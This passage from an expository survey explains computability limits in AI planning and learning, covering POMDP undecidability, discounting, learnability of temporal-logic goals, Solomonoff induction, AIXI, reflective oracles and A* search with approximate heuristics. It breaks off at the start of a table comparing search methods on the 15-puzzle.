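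The two probabilities are equal if *m* = *n*. Otherwise the mismatch test is at least 1.25 times as likely to succeed. With rows of 3 and 4 marks, for example, the match test succeeds with probability 4/512 and the mismatch test with probability 5/512.

To check a whole record, the environment runs one kind of test on every pair of rows and counts a success only if all the pairs succeed. Even a single wrong row gives the mismatch test an advantage of at least 1.25. The agent writes the record repeatedly. After a few thousand successes, the environment lets the agent reach the goal if the two kinds of success have occurred about equally often. If R halts, the agent can keep repeating the true record and will almost certainly reach the goal. If R runs forever, every record that ends with R halting contains an error, so the agent will almost certainly fail. An algorithm that tells these two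 cases apart would solve the halting problem.

The plan must be allowed to run for an unlimited time, because with any fixed limit on the number of steps, a planner could try every plan. Two rows of 100 marks pass a test about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, and no program can work out in general how long the rows will get before R halts.

The best chance of success is still lower semicomputable, because a planner can compute the best chance within one step, then within two, and so on.

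### What discounting changes

Many applications give the agent a reward at each step and *discount* later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward counts 0.95 times as much as the same reward one step earlier. Boutilier and colleagues note that discounting suits problems in which the process has a fixed probability of ending at each step, 5% in this example. They also think discounting is hard to justify in many realistic AI problems, where later rewards matter just as much as early ones.

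Discounting makes the distant future negligible. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, everything after step *n* is worth at most

0.95ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.95ⁿ⁺² + ... = 20 × 0.95ⁿ.

This is about 0.0101 for *n* = 148 and 0.0096 for *n* = 149. A planner who tolerates an error of 0.01 can therefore ignore everything after step 149. Finitely many plans remain, so an algorithm exists.

No agent could try all these plans, however. An agent with ten actions and no observations has 10¹⁴⁹ sequences to choose from. If it also receives one of two observations after each action, a policy has to specify an action for each of 2¹⁴⁹ − 1 possible histories. Practical methods avoid listing the plans. Heuristic search value iteration, for example, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable reward and explores beliefs until the two are close. Fijalkow and colleagues note that its guarantee of closing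 this gap relies on discounting.

The abstract of the 1999 paper by Madani and colleagues seems to contradict this. It lists discounted reward among the models for which they prove undecidability, and says the results "apply to corresponding approximation problems as well". If approximating means finding the best achievable reward to within a chosen error, this cannot be right for discounted rewards with a known upper limit, because the cut-off at step 149 does that. Fijalkow and colleagues also state that value iteration approximates discounted values to any precision. They cite a 2003 article by Madani, Hanks and Condon as showing that approximation is impossible, but only for the chance of eventually reaching a goal, which involves no discounting.

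Whether some policy earns more than an exact threshold can remain undecidable under discounting, much like the question facing the satisficer who accepts an option only if it is worth at least 1. If the best achievable total is exactly 10, no estimate with a margin of error, however small, can show whether some policy earns more than 10.

### Limits on memory and on what stays hidden

The undecidability results for POMDPs apply to agents with unlimited memory. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, give a simple example in which memory is useful. A blind agent can wait or commit. Each wait makes a hidden system ready with probability ½, and committing succeeds if the system is ready and fails permanently if it isn't. An agent that waits *k* times before committing succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which can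 be made arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to it, and the agent has to count its waits. An agent with no memory can instead commit with a small probability ε at every step, which succeeds with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), or about 98% when ε is 0.01.

A policy without memory is just a finite list of probabilities, and the agent's chance of success is a formula in those probabilities. The planner therefore has to find out whether some real numbers satisfy a set of equations and inequalities, which an algorithm can always decide. The same is true for any fixed amount of memory. Asadi and colleagues compare the two situations for the goal of eventually reaching a target state:

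| Question | Unlimited memory | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can one policy reach the target with probability 1? | Solvable in exponential time | NP-complete |
| Can policies get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| Can a policy reach the target with at least a given probability? | Undecidable | As hard as solving polynomial equations and inequalities in real numbers |

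A memory limit set in advance thus makes the designer's problem decidable, though the answer covers only policies that fit within the limit, and finding the best of them may still take very long. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the threshold question stays undecidable if the agent may have any finite amount of memory, because a plan that spells out a word of 1,000 letters needs only enough memory to track which of the 1,000 steps it has reached.

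Whether an algorithm exists also depends on the goal. Bertrand and colleagues show that, for every POMDP, an algorithm can approximate the best chance of avoiding a bad state forever. Their method computes rising lower bounds and falling upper bounds that converge to the true value. When the goal is to reach a target, the upper bounds may not fall to the true value.

Fijalkow and colleagues found a large class of POMDPs in which the bounds also meet for reaching a target. They call a POMDP *posterior-deterministic* if the current state, the action and the resulting observation together determine the next state. Once an agent in such a POMDP knows the state, it will always know it. The tiger problem belongs to this class because the tiger stays behind its door, so listening can only add to what the agent knows. If the tiger could move between rooms silently, the agent's knowledge would go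 out of date. The environment that checks R's record is outside the class because the agent doesn't see how the coins land.

The class also covers an agent that always sees its position but doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in, provided it starts with a probability for each. An example is a doctor who can observe a patient's condition but is unsure which of several models describes the disease. For every problem in the class, an algorithm by Fijalkow and colleagues computes the best chance of success to within any chosen error above zero by exploring the tree of beliefs the agent might come to hold. The main difficulty is that the agent may circle indefinitely among the same sets of possible states. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that when this happens, either the agent can learn as reliably as it likes which group of indistinguishable states it is in, or only finitely many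 beliefs can occur. Their algorithm handles both cases, but their main theorem doesn't limit its running time.

### Goals that no amount of experience can teach

So far the planner has known all the probabilities. An agent that must learn them by trial and error faces a different obstacle. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied agents whose goals are formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes endless sequences of states with operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, the goal of keeping a pole balanced on a moving cart can be written as "always upright".

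They asked when an agent can learn such a goal in the *probably approximately correct* sense. This requires that, for any tolerated error and risk of failure, the agent can find a near-optimal policy after a number of trials that depends only on those two figures and the numbers of states and actions, not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

The main example has two possible worlds. In both, the agent starts in a state *g* and wants to reach a state *h* eventually. One action moves it to *h* with probability *p*, the other moves it to a trap with probability *p*, and otherwise it stays at *g*. The two worlds differ only in which action is which. Always taking the right action reaches *h* with certainty, but the agent can only guess which action that is until it has left *g* at least once. The chance that it learns anything from *N* trials is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. If *p* is one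 in a million, 1,000 trials have about a 0.1% chance of helping. For any *N* the agent chooses, a small enough *p* makes the trials almost useless.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has achieved it. "The light is on for the first two steps" is learnable, while "the light comes on eventually" and "the light always stays on" are not. Yang and colleagues count only trials and put no limit on computing time, so a faster computer wouldn't help. The agent lacks information, like the job seeker who has not yet seen the later offers.

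An assumption about the world can make the problem solvable. If the agent knows that *p* is at least one in a thousand, it can find the right action in 3,000 trials with a probability of about 95%. Changing the goal can also make the problem solvable. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching *h*, with a discount factor of 0.95. If *p* is one in a million, even the right action is worth only about 0.00002, so an agent that tolerates an error of 0.01 may pick either action. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises this result. Roughly, a goal is learnable if a program can compute, for any tolerated error, how many steps determine the result to within that error, as in the 149-step calculation for discounted reward.

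To have agents pursue goals stated with "eventually" and "always", researchers often translate the LTL formula into rewards with adjustable settings. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* describes these rewards as proxies, because the best policy for them is guaranteed to be the best for the original formula only in a limit that the settings never reach.

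## How far from computable is an agent that must learn its world or predict other agents?

The agent that Yang and colleagues studied knew how many states its world had and only needed to learn the probabilities. A more general learner would assume only that some program generates its observations. Ray Solomonoff described a predictor of this kind in the 1960s, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. Neither is computable, but researchers have worked out how far from computable each one is and which assumptions make it uncomputable.

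### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's prior M gives a weight to every finite string of bits *x*:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^−|*p*|, summed over every program *p* that makes U print a string beginning with *x*.

U is a fixed universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time, and |*p*| is the number of bits it has read by the time it has printed *x*. The probability that |*p*| coin flips produce *p* is 2^−|*p*|, so M(*x*) is the probability that U's output begins with *x* when coin flips supply its program. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(*x*1)/M(*x*), where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1.

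This weighting favours simple explanations. Suppose the data are 100 alternating bits, 0101...01, and a 20-bit program prints alternating bits forever. Another program prints the same 100 bits and then only 1s, so it must also store the number 100. If that takes 15 more bits, the second program's weight is about 33,000 times smaller, and it contributes very little to the prediction.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an error bound for Solomonoff's predictor when the data come from any computable probability distribution. If a predictor that knew the distribution would make E errors, Solomonoff's predictor is expected to make at most E plus an amount on the order of √E.

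They also give a short proof that no program can compute these predictions. If one could, we could write a second program that prints 0 whenever M gives 1 a probability above ½ of coming next, and prints 1 otherwise. M gives each printed bit a probability of at most ½, so the first *n* bits together have a weight of at most 2⁻ⁿ. But the second program has a fixed length, say 500 bits, so whatever it prints has a weight of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The first 501 bits would then need a weight of at most 2⁻⁵⁰¹ and at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is impossible.

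We can still approximate M(*x*) from below with estimates that never decrease, as we can the halting probability. A prediction is the ratio of two such values, so its estimates can rise or fall, and it is only limit computable.

The prior is even harder to compute if it excludes programs that print a few bits and then nothing more, which M includes. Excluding them requires finding out which programs print forever. Turing considered this question in 1936, and no algorithm can revise its guesses so that they always settle on the right answer. Leike and Hutter prove that, for at least one universal machine, the prior without these programs is not even limit computable.

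### From prediction to action

AIXI applies the same idea to worlds that respond to what the agent does. At each step *k* it takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. If its life ends at step *m*, then at step *t* it takes the action that attains the first maximum in

max[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] max[aₜ₊₁] Σ[eₜ₊₁] ... max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + ... + rₘ) × ξ(e₁...eₘ ‖ a₁...aₘ).

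Here max[a] takes the highest value over the possible actions, and Σ[e] adds up the values for the possible percepts. The two alternate because the agent chooses each action after seeing the percept before it. The last factor is the probability of the percepts given the actions:

ξ(e₁...eₘ ‖ a₁...aₘ) = Σ[ν] 2^−K(ν) × ν(e₁...eₘ ‖ a₁...aₘ).

The sum runs over every world ν whose probabilities a program can approach from below, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. In the version without a fixed lifetime, a discount factor multiplies each reward and *m* goes to infinity.

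The formula makes the agent explore when exploring raises its expected total reward. Suppose only two worlds had any weight. A red lever gives a reward of 0.6 in both. A blue lever always gives 1 in the first world, which has a weight of ¼, and always gives 0 in the second, which has a weight of ¾. With one pull left, blue has an expected reward of only 0.25, so the agent pulls red. With ten pulls left, it can try blue and switch to red if blue gives nothing, for an expected total of ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 9 × 0.6 = 6.55. Ten pulls of red would give 6, so it tries blue.

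### AIXI's place in the hierarchy

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines its prior. If a program computed AIXI's policy, a computable world could simulate that policy, give no reward while the agent follows it, and give the full reward forever once the agent deviates. AIXI learns to predict what happens when it follows its own policy, so its expected reward would fall towards zero. But this world has a fixed weight *w* in the prior, so the expected reward for deviating is always at least *w*. Once AIXI's expected reward fell below *w*, its policy would no longer be the best, which is a contradiction.

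The levels Δₙ of the arithmetical hierarchy measure how far from computable the different versions are. A question belongs to Δₙ if it has both a Σₙ form and a Πₙ form. Δ₁ contains the computable questions and Δ₂ the limit-computable ones. Even trial and error cannot answer questions outside Δ₂.

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable world, which never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ (computable) |
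| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | at most Δ₃ | Δ₂ (limit computable) |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | at most Δ₄ | at most Δ₃ |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, revised definition | at most Δ₃ | Δ₂ (limit computable) |

Leike and Hutter show that, for some universal machines, AIXI under the original infinite-horizon definition is not limit computable, even within ε. They attribute this to two causes.

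One problem is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Their estimates may then keep changing order, so the agent's provisional choice never settles. Tolerating a small loss removes this problem. For example, the agent could keep its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by more than ε/2. Once the estimates are accurate enough, every switch gains at least ε/4 in true value, so the agent can switch only finitely often.

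The other cause is Hutter's original definition of value over an infinite future, which counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. This matters because some of AIXI's hypothetical worlds may end. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives a tiny reward and the world continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter revise the definition to count every reward the agent receives. The total then never falls as the calculation includes more time steps, which makes an ε-optimal version of AIXI limit computable.

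The first row of the table shows that learning, not planning, makes AIXI uncomputable. An agent that knows its computable world and discounts the future can compute a nearly optimal action by ignoring the distant future, as in the 149-step calculation. AIXI cannot compute one because it must weigh every program that might describe its world, including programs that never produce a prediction.

### Acting before the guesses settle

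An agent with a deadline can act on the current guess of a limit-computable procedure, but it has no general way to tell how accurate that guess is. If a program could compute how long the procedure must run to reach any given accuracy, we could run it that long and use its guess, so the quantity being estimated would be computable after all.

In Solomonoff's case, the error comes from programs that are cut off before they print the data. Suppose a 20-bit program explains the data perfectly but takes a billion steps to print them. A predictor that runs each program for a million steps gives this explanation no weight. There is no way to determine in general which of the programs that have printed nothing so far are slow and which will never print. Another hour of computing may therefore not improve the prediction.

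Hutter designed a computable version, AIXItl, that considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To avoid choosing a program because its estimate is too high, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length before it starts acting, and keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate their expected reward, as measured by ξ.

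There are about 2ˡ programs of at most *l* bits, so each action takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps, in addition to the initial proof search. If *l* is 100, about the length of a dozen typed characters, and *t* is 1,000, this is about 10³³ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 million years to choose one action.

AIXItl's optimality claim is relative to the same limits. Under this claim, its expected reward is at least as high as the estimate that any program of at most *l* bits and *t* steps gives of its own reward, provided that a short enough proof shows the program never overestimates. This proof requirement excludes many useful programs. A good chess program, for example, may have no such proof for a realistic estimate of its own success. It could give a valid lower bound of zero, but AIXItl would then have no reason to choose its moves.

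### Opponents without a computable best response

The world that defeated the computable version of AIXI did so by simulating it. Other players in a game may also try to predict the agent. Even a fixed, computable opponent can be impossible to play against perfectly.

In *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994), Knoblauch studied a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more in a given round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Knoblauch showed that a computable strategy can have a best response but no computable one. Nachbar and Zame proved a similar result for games with discounted payoffs in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996).

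In a simpler game that shows the idea, a guesser says "0" or "1" each round and a payer pays one euro or nothing. The payer treats the guess in round *k* as a prediction of what the *k*th program in some list will output. In round *n* it runs every program guessed so far for *n* steps, and it pays unless it discovers in that round that one of the guesses was wrong. Programs that never halt, or that output something other than 0 or 1, don't affect the payments.

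A guesser who is right about every program that outputs 0 or 1 receives a euro in every round, so a best response exists. But if a program played this best response, we could simulate the game and record its guesses. These guesses would separate the programs that output 0 from those that output 1, and the two groups are recursively inseparable, meaning that no algorithm can separate them.

Whether a small tolerance helps depends on how the guesser values the future. With a discount factor of 0.95, the guesser can again ignore everything after round 149. It can run in advance the payer's checks for the first 149 rounds and choose its guesses to match, which loses less than a cent overall.

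Now suppose that the guesser cares only about its long-run average earnings, and the payer stops paying forever once it discovers a wrong guess. Every computable sequence of guesses is wrong about at least one program that outputs 0 or 1, so every deterministic computable guesser averages zero, while the best response earns one euro per round. The problem therefore remains uncomputable even if the guesser is allowed to fall short of the best average by any fixed amount less than one euro.

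Opponents with limited memory don't cause this difficulty. Nachbar and Zame note that every strategy a finite automaton can play has a best response that a finite automaton can play. Facing such an opponent is like acting in a Markov decision process whose states are the opponent's internal states, so a best response only has to track those states. A Turing machine can find a best response to every such opponent, but no finite automaton can.

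### The grain-of-truth problem

The guesser knew the payer's strategy, but players usually have to learn each other's strategies while they play. The natural approach is to start with a probability for each possible strategy and update on what the other player does. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that when players learn this way in a repeated game, their play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. They assumed that every player gives the others' true strategies at least a small positive probability, a "grain of truth", and plays a best response to their own beliefs.

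The condition is hard to meet because a player's best response depends on beliefs about opponents who are also best-responding to their own beliefs. To meet it, we need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example of a class of strategies that contains its own best responses. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each strategy in the class cooperates until a preset round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to such opponents is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then defect forever. This strategy is also in the class.

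Adding "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. A player who has defected too early may now do better to cooperate again, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat and will cooperate in return. No strategy in the original class does this, and neither does tit for tat, which never defects first. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because a learner that weighs many possible strategies usually has to be more powerful than any of them.

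The game of *matching pennies* shows why predicting another agent is difficult. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player ran the other's program to predict its move, the first program would simulate the second simulating the first, and neither would finish. If one player became predictable, the other could exploit it. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose at random with equal probability, but a player who maximises expected reward has a reason to do so only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value.

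### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that a Turing machine can consult in a single step. Leike and colleagues use a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle. A question names a machine T that can flip coins, an input *x* and a fraction *p*. The oracle follows three rules:

- It answers 1 if T outputs 1 on *x* with probability greater than *p*.
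- It answers 0 if T outputs 0 on *x* with probability greater than 1 − *p*.
- Otherwise it may give either answer and may choose at random.

Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of the prediction. A deterministic oracle would be wrong, for the same reason that Strachey's test T is wrong about P. A reflective oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the third rule applies and both answers are allowed.

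The oracle also solves AIXI's problem with ties. To choose between actions A and B, whose values V(A) and V(B) lie between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. The oracle answers 1 if A is better and 0 if B is better. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but either action is then optimal.

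The strategies that a machine with coin flips and access to one reflective oracle can play include every computable strategy. Leike and colleagues show that this class also includes the best response to beliefs spread over the whole class, so players who draw on it have a grain of truth.

Reflective oracles are not computable, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and assigns provisional answers to the first *k*, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the machines in those questions for *k* steps to check that the answers are consistent, then adds the next question. If no consistent extension exists, it revises earlier answers. Each question has finitely many rounded answers, so the algorithm revises each stage finitely many times, and the answers converge to those of a reflective oracle.

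A reflective oracle therefore cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine could use it to predict how a limit-computable oracle would answer a question about the machine, and then always do the opposite. Random answers would not prevent this, because the machine would have computed their probabilities beforehand and its own output would be fixed.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

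*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, corrects and extends the 2016 work. It points out that the earlier paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and it constructs the class of strategies and beliefs that a solution needs. Players who know the rules of a computable repeated game and hold these beliefs eventually play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, such players come to choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability if they discount the future heavily.

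Players who don't know the game can keep playing poorly even if they have a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Each could do better by reacting to the other's pattern, but each started with a strong belief that departing from its own pattern would mean a reward of zero forever. They never depart from their patterns, so they never discover that the belief is false.

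*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that world for a while, and then picks again. This makes it try actions that a strict maximiser would avoid. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, with certain limit-computable strategies of this kind, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 for any ε above zero. This holds in every computable game with any number of players.

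This seems to conflict with a 2001 result by Foster and Young. They showed that players of a game such as matching pennies almost certainly fail to learn to predict each other if their payoffs are shifted by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range. Exact ties between actions then have probability zero, so players who maximise expected reward never randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs so that two actions have exactly equal value. Their equilibrium therefore depends on exact ties, which seems fragile for real agents.

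The players also have to share one reflective oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They suggest that this assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It is also easier to justify for an agent that only has to predict itself, such as Self-AIXI, which replaces planning with predictions of its own later actions. Limit computability doesn't ensure that separate agents share an oracle, because two programs that search for one in different orders may settle on different ones. The convergence theorem also describes the strategies only in the limit, so it doesn't cover agents that have to move while the answers are still changing.

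### Considering fewer worlds

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI are uncomputable because they consider every computable world. No program can list exactly the programs that always produce a prediction. If such a list existed, we could use it to write a program that always produces a prediction but differs from the *n*th program on the *n*th bit, so it would be missing from the list. A predictor that includes every computable world therefore has to include programs that may never produce a prediction.

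An agent with a smaller set of hypotheses can avoid this. Suppose it considers 1,000 computable worlds that never end. The weighted average of their predictions is computable, so by Leike and Hutter's result for known worlds, an agent that discounts the future can compute a nearly optimal action. The set can be infinite, as long as every program in it has a time limit. For example, a predictor could give every program only *n*² steps to predict the *n*th bit and replace any late answer with a 50–50 guess. An algorithm for planning with these predictions exists, though the planning may still be intractable.

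Uncomputable best responses have a different source. The guesser was certain about its opponent, so changing its hypotheses would not have helped. It would have a computable best response if the opponent had a fixed amount of memory. A computable strategy would also be enough if the guesser discounted the future and accepted a small loss.

A smaller set may leave out the true world, in which case Solomonoff's guarantee no longer applies. This is especially likely when the world contains agents similar to the predictor. A predictor that averages *n* programs, each running for up to *n*² steps, needs about *n*³ steps for its *n*th prediction, which is more than it allows any of those programs. If two such predictors try to predict each other, the behaviour of each may match none of the programs the other averages.

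## How much work does a good heuristic save?

A route planner with a complete map and no opponents can in principle compute the best route, but the map may be far too large to search in full. The planner uses a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the destination, to decide where to search first. How much of the map it can skip depends on the error in the estimate and on whether it must prove that its route is the shortest.

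### A* on a small map

The standard algorithm for finding a shortest path with a heuristic is A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968. A* keeps a queue of the places it has found. For each one, it adds the distance travelled to get there to the estimated distance remaining to the goal. It always examines the place with the lowest total next, which means removing it from the queue and adding the places its roads lead to.

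Suppose the planner wants to get from S to G on these one-way roads:

- S to A costs 2, and S to B costs 3.
- A to C costs 4, and A to G costs 10.
- B to D costs 3, and D to G costs 4.
- C to G costs 5.

The heuristic puts the remaining cost at 6 from A, 6 from B, 5 from C and 4 from D.

| Step | Place examined | Queue afterwards (cost so far + estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 2 + 6 = 8; B: 3 + 6 = 9 |
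| 2 | A | B: 9; C: 6 + 5 = 11; G: 12 + 0 = 12 |
| 3 | B | D: 6 + 4 = 10; C: 11; G: 12 |
| 4 | D | G: 10 + 0 = 10; C: 11 |
| 5 | G | The search stops with a route that costs 10 |

After step 2, A* has a route that costs 12. It continues because a route through B might cost as little as 9, and it stops only when G has the lowest total. The route it returns is guaranteed to be optimal if the heuristic is *admissible*, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. If the estimate for B had been 10 (the true figure is 7), A* would have stopped with the route through C, which costs 11.

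Examining A did not help, but A* had to do it because A's estimated total of 8 meant that a route costing 8 was still possible. In general, a search must examine every reachable node whose estimated total is below the optimal cost in order to find an optimal solution (Fickert, Gu and Ruml, 2022, *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search*). A better heuristic leaves fewer such nodes. If the heuristic had given A's true remaining cost of 9, A's total would have been 11, and A* would have gone straight through B and D.

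### The price of an error

The first results on heuristic error assumed a single goal and only one path to each node. Under these assumptions, Pohl proved in 1977 that if the heuristic's estimate is too low by at most a constant, the number of nodes A* examines grows only in proportion to the distance to the goal.

If every step costs 1 and can be undone, a detour of *k* steps off the optimal route adds 2*k* to the total cost, *k* out and *k* back. If the heuristic's estimate is always 4 too low, the detour's estimated total cost stays below the optimal cost only while 2*k* is less than 4, so A* has to look just one step off the route. With three branches at every node and a goal 40 steps away, this adds about 80 nodes, and doubling the distance doubles that number.

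An error proportional to the remaining distance is much worse, because it is largest at the start, where a wrong turn can lead into the biggest part of the tree. If the estimate is too low by a fraction δ and the goal is *d* steps away, detours from the start can be up to δ*d*/(2 − δ) steps long. In the same tree, a 10% error allows detours of two steps and means A* has to examine 54 nodes off the route, while a 50% error allows detours of thirteen steps and means it has to examine about 4 million. Gaschnig proved in the 1970s that the number of these extra nodes grows exponentially with *d* for any fixed percentage error. He also showed that it stays polynomial if the error grows only as the logarithm of the remaining distance, and Pearl found in 1984 that essentially the same bounds hold on average.

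Most real problems have many solutions. Dinh, Dinh and colleagues (2012), in *The Time Complexity of A∗ with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces*, give a bound that allows for this. If an admissible heuristic is at most a fraction δ too low, and each node of the search tree has *b* branches, A* examines at most

2*b*^(δ*d*) + *d* × N

nodes, where N is the number of solutions that cost less than (1 + δ)*d*.

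The first term covers the top of the tree. Suppose *b* = 3, *d* = 40 and the error is at most 10%. A node five steps down that leads to no solution shorter than 44 steps is at least 39 steps from a solution. Its estimate is therefore at least 35.1 and its total at least 40.1, which is more than 40, so A* never examines it. The same is true of all deeper nodes of this kind, which leaves only the start and the four levels below it. These contain 121 nodes, and the formula gives a slightly higher figure, 2 × 3⁴ = 162. With an error of up to 50%, the first term is 2 × 3²⁰, or about 7 billion. A search without a heuristic might have to examine more than 10¹⁹ nodes.

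The second term covers the paths to optimal or nearly optimal solutions, which A* may have to follow almost to the end. Each such solution adds at most 40 nodes, so a million of them can add 40 million. In an extreme case, every node at depth 40 is a goal, and a search that accepts any solution will reach one in 40 steps, whichever path it takes. But if the estimate is one step too low everywhere, every node above depth 40 has an estimated total of 39 steps, and A* must examine all 6 × 10¹⁸ of them before it can accept a goal at depth 40. Dinh and colleagues prove that, however small the percentage error, some trees force A* to examine at least *b*^(*d* − 1) nodes.

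When near-optimal solutions are rarer, a more accurate heuristic reduces search roughly as the first term predicts. Dinh and colleagues tested this on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. On most instances, the logarithm of the number of nodes examined rose almost linearly with the permitted error. However, such accurate estimates are hard to compute quickly. For sliding-tile puzzles of any size, the best fast method they cite guarantees only that its solution is at most 19 times as long as the shortest.

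### When almost perfect is not good enough

*How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2007) shows that in common planning problems, search still takes a lot of computation when the estimate has a small constant error. Pohl's result suggests that it would take little, but Pohl assumed that only one path leads to each state, and in these problems many paths lead to the same state.

One of Helmert and Röger's examples is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. The shortest plan is obviously to carry two balls across, go back, and repeat. They calculated how many states A* must examine to find this plan when the heuristic's estimate is too low by a small constant.

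| Balls | Actions in shortest plan | Reachable states | Examined if estimate is 1 too low | Examined if estimate is 3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

The numbers are so large because the robot can carry the balls in any order. When half of the 16 balls are across, they can be any of 12,870 sets of eight, and each set occurs in some shortest plan. At every state on a shortest plan, the steps taken so far plus the steps remaining total 47. If the heuristic underestimates the remaining steps by 1, the estimated total is 46, so A* has to examine all of these states. With an error of 3, it examines almost every state in the problem, as it would with no heuristic.

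Other domains behave similarly. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm restacks towers of blocks, Helmert and Röger consider moving one block from the top of a tower to the bottom. With an error of 1, A* must examine 254 states for a tower of 8 blocks and 2.6 million for a tower of 14. In Miconic, a lift-scheduling domain, an error of 4 is enough to make A* search nearly the whole space, which more than triples in size with each extra passenger.

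With a perfect estimate, no state would have an estimated total cost below the optimal cost, but computing such an estimate may be infeasible. Helmert and Röger report that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time program can compute even an almost perfect estimate for the planning benchmarks that are NP-hard to solve optimally.

Gripper isn't hard in this sense, because a planner can treat the balls as interchangeable, and the arms too. A state then only has to record the robot's room and the number of balls in each place, so the 16-ball task has 96 states instead of 10 million. The exponential work therefore comes from running A* on a description that gives every ball its own name.

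Helmert and Röger argue that the main difficulty in optimal planning is proving that no shorter plan exists, not finding the best one. Two leading optimal planners of the time each solved at most 8 of the 20 standard Gripper tasks. FF, a planner that accepts any plan, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

### Giving up the proof

A planner can skip some of the work of proving its route optimal by using *weighted A**, which multiplies every heuristic estimate by a number *w* greater than 1. If the heuristic is admissible, the resulting route is at most *w* times as long as the shortest one. On the small map with *w* = 2, the totals for A and B are 14 and 15. The search examines A, finds G with a total of 12, and stops. It never examines B or D, and its route has length 12 instead of 10.

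Weighting the estimate removes the problem with Gripper. If the estimate falls by 1 with each step along a shortest plan, a weight of 1.5 lowers the total by 0.5 per step. States further along the plan then come first in the queue, so the search rarely goes back to try the balls in another order. In tests by Fickert and colleagues, weighted A* with *w* = 1.5 solved all 20 Gripper tasks, and 995 of 1,652 planning tasks overall, with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task.

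The best new method solved 1,052 problems. It alternates among three queues, one of which serves mainly to raise the proven minimum cost of any solution. Variants that concentrated on reaching a goal quickly did worse, because a planner has to find a plan and also raise this minimum far enough to prove even that the plan is within 50% of the optimum.

*Greedy search* gives up the guarantee altogether. It ignores the cost so far and always examines the node that seems closest to the goal. In *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs*, Wilt and Ruml (2011) compared the three methods on one position of the 15-puzzle, a four-by-four tray of numbered sliding tiles. They varied the cost of moving a tile and counted the nodes each method examined.

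| Cost of moving a tile | A* | Weighted A* (*w* = 3) | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
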